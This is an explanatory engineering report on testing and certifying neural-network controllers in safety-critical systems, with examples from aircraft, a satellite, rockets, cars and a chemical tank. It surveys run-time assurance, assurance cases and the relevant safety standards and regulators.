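For the scenario hybrid, the most likely cause is the conventional controller, since every switch to it replaced the network with a weaker controller. Engineers need to test a fallback against the same formula as the network, even though they tend to trust it because it is conventional. They then need to test the complete loop, including the switch.

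Song and colleagues recommend switching by scenario, which did best overall on their wider set of measures, but their searches for violations support this less. In cruise control, the scenario hybrid failed in 13 of 120 trials, compared with two to six for the other hybrids. Averaging the two controllers' outputs is not a general solution either. If the network fails and calls for coolant at 322 K when the tank needs 273 K, the average is 297.5 K, which may be far too warm. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging sends the vehicle straight into it.

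Switching back to the network also causes problems. If the network regains control as soon as the tank's temperature drops below 376.5 K, it may repeat the same error, causing the two controllers to alternate. The usual remedy is to switch back only at a lower temperature, such as 374 K, or to let an operator decide.

A PID fallback needs extra care because its integral term keeps growing while the network is in control. Suppose the tank stays 0.5 K above the PID controller's target for ten hours, and the integral term changes the commanded coolant temperature by 2 K for every kelvin-hour of error. When the PID controller takes over, its command is off by 10 K. Engineers prevent this by continually resetting the idle controller so that its output matches the network's.

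A good network may never trigger the monitor during trials, which leaves the protection untested. A hazard analysis for planned flights of a neural controller, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), addresses this with separate tests of collision avoidance and the geofence (a boundary the aircraft may not cross), in which a scripted controller replaces the network. The engineers were also to simulate every scenario before flying it. For the tank, a script that deliberately warms the coolant would test the monitor in the same way, first in the simulator and then on the real plant with the monitor's threshold set much lower.

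### Two kinds of protection on one aircraft

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight-control systems. Learned controllers first flew it in December 2022, in a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In September 2023 one of them flew a mock dogfight against a human-piloted F-16.

The main protection was a system of "safety trips" from the late 1990s, which monitors over 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot on board. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called the learned controllers "completely unproven robots" but rated every flight as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

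This arrangement let the teams change the learned part quickly. Edwards Air Force Base reports that they changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, while the safety trips did not change. In the dogfights, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart, and a safety pilot who waited for a visible mistake would have reacted too late.

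The safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. This doesn't show how often the automatic trips acted in the whole programme, which would be more useful to know. DARPA (2023) reports that the December 2022 flights had no major issues but differed in some ways from the simulations. Learned controllers have kept flying on the X-62A since then. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions a team that trained a new type of network and had it flying live within six months.

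Singletary and colleagues tried the blending method on the same aircraft in September 2024. Their system, Guardrails, used a level 180-degree turn as its fallback manoeuvre and completed all 14 test points over five flights, some of them with a pilot who tried to break the limits. In the altitude test, it kept the aircraft between an 18,700-foot floor and a 22,700-foot ceiling while the pilot tried to fly through each in turn.

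In the load test, a guarantee that held in the model did not fully hold in flight. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, Guardrails capped the commanded load at 4 g. In the method's equations, the aircraft's load follows the command without overshooting, so capping the command also caps the load. The real aircraft exceeded the limits by fractions of a g, which Singletary and colleagues attribute to the delay between the command and the aircraft's response. This did no harm here, but the limits used in such a filter, as in a simulation test, should be somewhat stricter than the real ones.

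A human pilot gave the commands in these flights, so they don't show how Guardrails would work with a network. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related filter around a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. A network might test a filter in ways that a pilot wouldn't, for instance by flying along a limit for minutes because its reward is highest there.

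### A satellite that can safely do nothing

In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) describe what they believe is the first AI-based controller to turn a satellite in space. The satellite, InnoCube, weighs 4.2 kg and turns by spinning up small wheels inside its body. A network trained entirely in simulation set the torque of these wheels once a second. The network's first successful test in orbit was on 30 October 2025.

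A separate program called the Safety Cage ran alongside the network. It limited the speed and torque of the wheels, and it would switch the controller off if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second, because that could strain the antennas. This check was necessary because the wheel speed limits alone did not prevent such rotation. Based on the published figures, a wheel at its speed limit can turn a satellite that starts at rest at about 12 degrees per second around two of its axes, but at about 24 around the third. Each experiment lasted at most 15 minutes.

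The fallback was to send no commands. That is safe for InnoCube because the solar panels on all its long sides collect enough power even while it tumbles. The Safety Cage never intervened. This may be partly because Djebko and colleagues had retrained the network with a penalty for turning faster than 10 degrees per second, half the limit. The original network was trained without a limit on rotation speed and might have triggered a shutdown during large turns.

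In two sets of manoeuvres, 13 in all, the network turned the satellite to its target orientation and held it within 1 degree on every axis. The manoeuvres took longer than in simulation, averaging 66 seconds instead of 34 in the set of seven. The simulator left out some faults of the real wheels, which could take up to 20 seconds to start and sometimes ignored commands near zero speed. The satellite estimated its orientation only by adding up gyroscope readings, so a slow drift in the gyroscope would not appear in the reported errors.

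InnoCube's conventional controller settled within 1 degree in only 5 of 13 manoeuvres. However, its designers had tuned it for a mission that never needed accuracy better than 17 degrees, so the comparison is weak evidence about conventional control in general.

Free-flying inspection, in which one spacecraft moves around another, is harder to keep safe because doing nothing may lead to a collision. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) describes drone tests of neural controllers for this task, with run-time assurance enforcing several limits on position and speed. Drones expose the controllers to real sensors and disturbances, but they don't move like spacecraft in orbit.

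### No known flight on a launch vehicle

No learned controller is publicly known to have flown a launch vehicle. The work Djebko and colleagues cite on steering rockets through aerodynamic disturbances took place in simulation. Companies may have tried more than they have published, but a rocket is a difficult first application because it has no safe idle state and no pilot.

A rocket landing illustrates how early the fallback would have to act. Suppose a rocket is descending at 60 metres per second and its engine can slow it by 10 metres per second every second. It needs $60^2/(2 \times 10) = 180$ metres to stop. If switching to a conventional controller takes half a second, the rocket falls another 30 metres first, so the switch has to begin above 210 metres for any fallback to stop the rocket in time. Rockets save fuel by braking late, so an efficient landing runs close to this limit.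 The monitor would therefore need a narrow margin to avoid triggering the fallback on many normal landings, but a narrow margin would depend on knowing the engine's delay to within a fraction of a second.

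## What safety standards and regulators ask for

After tests and trials, a learned controller still needs approval, for example from a chemical plant's safety manager or an aviation authority. The approvers did not build the controller, so they need a written argument they can check.

### An assurance case for the tank

An assurance case starts with one claim about the whole system. Engineers divide that claim into smaller ones until a test, a calculation or a record can support each one directly, and they list the assumptions behind the argument. A reviewer then checks whether each piece of evidence is sound, and whether the original claim would follow if all the smaller ones were true.

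Suppose that the company accepts one burst vessel in 10,000 years. The control system (the network with its monitor and fallback) normally keeps the tank below 380 K. If it fails, an interlock shuts the reaction down at 380 K, and if that fails too, a relief valve vents the vessel before it bursts. If the tank reaches 380 K at most once a year, and the interlock and the valve each fail at most once in 100 times, the rate of bursts is at most

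$$1 \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\ \text{per year}$$

The case then looks like this, again with invented numbers:

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim: the tank bursts at most once in 10,000 years | The five claims below | One fault could disable several protections |
| A. The reaction cannot run away below 380 K | Hazard analysis, laboratory measurements of heat release | A side reaction that nobody measured |
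| B. The control system lets the tank reach 380 K at most once a year (**weakest link**) | 3,000 random simulated runs, 30 searches, a reachability proof if a tool can find one, a supervised trial on the real tank | Model error, and few hours on the real tank |
| C. The interlock fails at most once in 100 times | Failure records for its thermometer and valves, a yearly function test | Faults that the yearly test does not exercise |
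| D. The shutdown stops the temperature rise in time | Simulated shutdowns from 380 K, a trial with a harmless liquid | More of chemical A in the tank than expected |
| E. The relief valve fails at most once in 100 times | Sizing calculation, inspections | A reaction faster than the valve was sized for |

The case assumes that the feed stays within its recorded range, that operators clean the jacket before it loses 10% of its heat transfer, and that nobody retrains the network without repeating the tests. It also assumes that the interlock has its own thermometer and valves.

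Claim B is the weakest part of the argument because most of its evidence comes from the simulator. The 3,000 random runs showed that the simulated tank reaches 380 K less than about 0.3 times a year, but the real tank may behave differently. By the rule of three, operating records alone would support "at most once a year" only after three years in which the real tank never reached 380 K.

An error in claim B would do limited harm, however. If the tank reached 380 K three times a year, the calculated burst rate would rise to one in about 3,300 years, and the operators would soon notice because every shutdown stops production. An interlock that shared the network's thermometer would be more dangerous. If the thermometer stuck at 370 K, both would act on the wrong temperature, so the company could no longer multiply by 1/100 for the interlock.

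Claim D needs checking because closing the feed also removes a source of cooling. The feed enters at 298 K, and in a tank at 380 K it absorbs more than twice as much heat as the jacket can remove at its coldest. With MathWorks' values, a tank at 380 K that still holds 2 kmol of A per cubic metre would warm by about another 12 K after the feed closed, even with coolant at 273 K. The interlock would therefore also have to flood the tank with cold solvent, or act at a lower temperature.

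### Control and protection in chemical plants

The tank's case separates control from safety, as the process industry has done for decades. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety functions, and IEC 61511 applies it to chemical plants and refineries. Under IEC 61511, the basic process control system keeps the plant producing, while a separate safety-instrumented system acts only when a limit is crossed. The safety system must be independent enough that a fault in the controller cannot disable it.

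IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that acts rarely, the level sets how often it may fail when needed: less than once in 10 times at SIL 1, once in 100 at SIL 2, once in 1,000 at SIL 3 and once in 10,000 at SIL 4. The tank's interlock needs SIL 2.

Under IEC 61511, engineers also can't assume that an ordinary control system causes a dangerous situation less often than once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years), unless they build it to the safety standard. If they count it as a layer of protection, they may claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk. These limits apply to PID controllers and neural networks alike. A company can therefore run a learned controller without counting it as protection, and the safety argument then depends on equipment that engineers already know how to assess. ENEOS did much the same with its butadiene column.

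The quality of the controller still matters. The SIL figures for rarely used functions apply only if the function is needed at most once a year. If the network pushed the tank to 380 K every month, the interlock would fall under the stricter scale for frequent or continuous use, which limits dangerous failures per hour. Every shutdown also leads to a restart, which takes the tank through conditions that the network may not have been trained on.

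Using a network inside the safety system would be much harder to justify. IEC 61508 contains little on machine learning, and its one explicit entry on artificial intelligence, which concerns fault correction, advises against the technique at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, partly fills this gap. It discusses AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The tank falls into the second category.

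The certification firm Nemko Digital points out that companies can't be certified against TR 5469 because it is a technical report. Its planned successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. In its entry for the first part, *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN describes it as a document to use together with existing functional-safety standards, so a company would still need IEC 61511 for the interlock.

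### Target failure rates and what they measure

Other industries also set numerical targets, but for different things:

| Field | What the target covers | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Process industry, SIL 2 | A rarely used protection function | Fails less than once in 100 times |
| Process industry, SIL 3 | A continuously working safety function | Less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours |
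| Large passenger aircraft | Catastrophic failure | Less than about one in a billion flight hours |
| Large passenger aircraft | Hazardous failure, for example with serious injuries | Less than about one in 10 million flight hours |
| Large passenger aircraft | Major failure, for example a much higher crew workload | Less than about one in 100,000 flight hours |
| Cars, strictest level (ASIL D) | Random hardware faults that violate a safety goal | Less than one in 100 million hours |
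| US space launch | Flight safety system | Works 999 times in 1,000, with 95% confidence |

Engineers usually show that hardware meets such a target by adding up the failure rates of its parts. That method doesn't work for software, which doesn't wear out but fails whenever a situation arises that its developers handled wrongly. In aviation, software therefore gets a design assurance level instead of a failure rate. The levels run from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to E (a failure has no effect on safety), and higher levels require stricter development and checking.

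A network has no parts with known failure rates either, and it doesn't fit the development process that aviation uses for other software.

### Where aviation's chain of requirements breaks

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, relies on tracing each requirement down to the code, and a trained network interrupts this chain.

In the US, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes where the chain of requirements breaks. The lowest level of requirements is the trained network itself, which nobody derived from the level above. Below this gap, the program that runs the network is ordinary software, so a reviewer can trace it to the network's definition, but this shows only that the aircraft runs the trained network.

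Failure analysis has the same difficulty. Engineers normally list the ways a component can fail and work out the consequences of each, but the FAA notes that they may not be able to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance. It suggests stress-testing the network extensively, then doing further tests on the system and the whole aircraft.

### What EASA and the FAA ask instead

EASA's answer is learning assurance, which adds checks on the data and the training. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its concept papers require applicants to do the following, among other things:

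- show that the training and test data suit the intended operating domain, without critical gaps;
- measure performance on independent data that reflect real operation;
- give a numerical limit on how much worse the network may do on new inputs (a generalisation bound);
- show that moving the network to the aircraft's computer has not degraded it;
- record how each version came about, from raw data to finished network.

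Developers of a learned controller would struggle with the first two items, because a controller's actions affect its later inputs. Data from one version of the tank's network may not represent the states that a retrained version visits, so the developers would need to collect new closed-loop runs after every retraining.

EASA also restricts where it will accept networks at first. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote a rule that excludes criticality levels A and B and allows only supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer. Nearly all the controllers tested in the nine-system study were trained by reinforcement learning, so they would not qualify. The ACAS Xu networks, which learned to imitate a table, would meet the training requirement but probably not the criticality limit.

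In June 2026, EASA released a third version of its concept paper, which EASA (2026) describes as extending its guidance to reinforcement learning and advanced automation, including operations with no human present. This version was still a proposal when comments closed in August.

EASA's 2025 rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, is meant to turn this line of work into regulation. EASA presents it as a response to the European Union's AI Act, and it translates the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into specifications for aviation. *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, from Avionics and Testing Innovations, reports that a further proposal was planned for 2026 and would apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

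The FAA started with individual projects, working out the required evidence with each applicant in an "issue paper". It encourages companies to begin with low-risk functions. Collins Aerospace, for example, used a small network to suggest efficient cruising altitudes. The function is only level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. Collins submitted a description of the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results, and agreed with the FAA in an approved issue paper on how such evidence could meet the rules. This is a precedent for certifying a network that advises the pilot, but not one that moves the controls.

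The FAA also separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. A company may collect flight data and train an improved version of a learned system, but that version needs safety assurance before release. The FAA treats systems that learn in flight as a research topic, since nobody can approve every version in advance.

For trained networks, the FAA wants developers to set and meet requirements for measurable properties. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six:

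- precision, or how closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data;
- behaviour inside and outside the operating domain;
- expected error;
- statistical confidence in the output;
- sensitivity to small changes in the input;
- completeness of the data.

Reinforcement learning is awkward for regulators partly because the precision of the trained network is hard to measure. The data for the cruising altitudes can contain a right answer for every input, but nobody has a list of correct coolant temperatures for the tank, since the network had to find them by trial and error. An engineer could train a second network to imitate the first and measure its precision against the first network's outputs, but the second network would also learn the first one's mistakes.

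### The joint standard and its limits

Engineers and regulators from North America and Europe have worked since 2019 on a common standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, calls ED-324. It treats the network and its data processing as a single unit. Developers specify, train and verify this unit, then implement it under the existing software and hardware standards.

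The first issue of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) will cover only fixed networks trained by supervised learning, and only up to assurance level C. This will leave out most of the controllers that interest control engineers. Developers can't use the document if the hazard assessment gives a higher level. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a later issue.

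In August 2025 the committee was dealing with about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. The target is now 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027, so developers of learned flight controllers are unlikely to have an agreed standard before then.

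Another option is ASTM F3269, a standard practice for bounding a complex function with run-time assurance, which relies on a monitor and a fallback. Run-time assurance suits a reinforcement-learning controller better because it doesn't depend on how the controller learned. But it works only if a simple fallback exists for every dangerous situation, and a landing rocket may not have one.

### Spacecraft and launches

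The European space standards body, ECSS, has published a handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, with guidelines for developing and verifying machine-learning functions for space. The guidelines are advisory and become binding only if a project writes them into its contract requirements.

US launch rules rely more on a safety system separate from the controller. Under Part 450 of the federal regulations, an operator needs a highly reliable flight safety system if a foreseeable failure could be expected to cause more than 0.01 casualties among the public. If the rocket leaves its permitted corridor, this system ends the flight, for instance by shutting down the engines or destroying the vehicle. It usually has its own tracking and computer, so it can act even if the guidance has failed.

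A rocket's flight safety system must have a reliability of 0.999 with 95% confidence. By the rule of three, showing this by testing the complete system alone would take about 3,000 successful activations, so operators rely on duplicated parts, component tests and analysis. A learned controller could fly on a rocket with such a system with far less evidence than it would need on an airliner. The operator must still analyse hazards from the rocket's software, and the flight safety system protects people on the ground, not the rocket or its payload.

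### Three standards for one car

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed radar chip that makes a learned cruise controller brake too late. If the controller brakes late because low sun hides the car ahead, even though every part works as designed, the relevant standard is ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It requires developers to look for conditions in which a fault-free system is still not good enough, and to reduce the number of such conditions that remain unknown.

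ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance specific to AI. If the controller brakes late because its training data contained very few examples of the car ahead braking hard, developers would use this document to trace the weakness to the data and decide what evidence would show they have fixed it. The draft's contents list, published by ISO, includes sections on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems and on links to safety work on the whole vehicle, so a manufacturer uses all three documents together.

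These standards are voluntary in themselves, whereas UN regulations bind the countries that apply them. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. It allows manufacturers to verify their safety concept partly by simulation, particularly for situations that are hard to stage on a track or a road. They have to show what the simulator covers, that it is valid for the situation being simulated, and how its results compare with physical tests. Approval also includes tests on a track and on public roads.

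Under that rule, a manufacturer could simulate thousands of cut-ins by other cars but would have to stage some of them to show that the simulator predicts the results. The fast simulator in the SimFusion study would probably have failed this check for cut-ins, because the detailed simulator confirmed none of the failures that the fast one found.

### Status in late 2026

Several of the documents most relevant to learned controllers are still drafts:

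| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Second editions, published in 2010 and 2016 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024, advice only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In preparation; comments on the committee draft of Part 3 (examples) closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project data |
| EASA concept paper | Issue 2 published in March 2024; Issue 3 proposed on 3 June 2026 |
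| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed on 10 November 2025; EASA still described it as a proposal in September 2026 |
| FAA roadmap | Version I, from 2024; the FAA had no draft aircraft-certification policy open for comment on 28 September 2026 |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Draft |
| ASTM F3269 | Published, revised in 2021 |
| ECSS-E-HB-40-02A | Published in 2024, advice only |
| US launch rules, Part 450 | In effect since 2021; a presidential order of August 2025 called for a review |
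| ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Published in 2018 (second edition) and 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 as a specification, a step below a full international standard |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force since 2021 |

### Can simulated tests alone justify a learned controller?

A chemical plant could in principle switch on a learned controller mainly on the basis of simulated tests, provided that its safety argument does not rely on the controller to reduce risk. The interlock and the relief valve still need physical tests. If the company claims that the controller itself makes accidents less likely, simulations are not enough evidence, and IEC 61511 limits how much risk reduction the company can claim in any case.

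In aviation, simulation can supply much of the evidence about a network, but developers must also test the finished software on the computer that will run it, and test the system in the aircraft. Launch rules are closer to those for chemical plants, because the public's protection depends mainly on a separate system. For automated cars on motorways, UN Regulation 157 requires track and road tests, so simulation alone is not enough.

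Requirements differ mostly because some systems can depend more than others on separate protection when the controller fails. A chemical plant can usually shut down, and an uncrewed rocket can be destroyed over the sea. An airliner has to keep flying, and a car on a motorway can't always stop safely where it is, so their regulators have to know more about the controller.

### Too strict or too weak?

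Developers' most practical complaint is cost. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and avionics makers, warn that if the FAA and EASA don't agree on a process, companies will have to certify the same network twice, which would probably be too expensive for machine learning to be used in aircraft at all. They want the authorities to adopt the joint standard and recognise each other's findings. Even if the authorities did so, it would not help a developer whose controller was trained by reinforcement learning or needs level A or B, because the joint standard excludes both.

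Other developers doubt that networks need special treatment. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, an industry representative named Ford argues that engineers should verify each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a network. This is reasonable for a function such as the altitude advice, where a pilot can reject a bad suggestion, but much less convincing for a flight controller. Nobody can observe a billion hours of behaviour, which is why aviation came to rely on checking the development process.

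The FAA objects that the joint standard puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished network. The nine-system study partly supports this view. Its learned rocket lander failed in the first simulation of every trial, and perfect training records would not have changed that. But measurements of single outputs can also mislead, as Bak and Tran showed when they found collisions with the ACAS Xu prototypes. Neither approach replaces testing the closed loop against a formula.

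The demands may also be too weak. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA asks for explanations that suit the situation and expects additional safety measures instead when nobody can fully explain a network. A pilot may reasonably find that unsatisfactory, although a detailed explanation of a network's output wouldn't prove that the output was right.

Separate protection is also incomplete, because an interlock guards only against hazards that somebody foresaw. The tank's interlock reacts to temperature. If the network saved coolant in a way that slowly produced a toxic by-product at 370 K, neither the interlock nor the relief valve would act.

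Human supervision may also be less reliable than it appears. The altitude network counts as low-risk partly because a pilot makes the decision, but EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. A pilot who has accepted many good suggestions may stop checking them carefully. Developers who rely on the pilot as a safeguard would have to test how often pilots notice bad suggestions.
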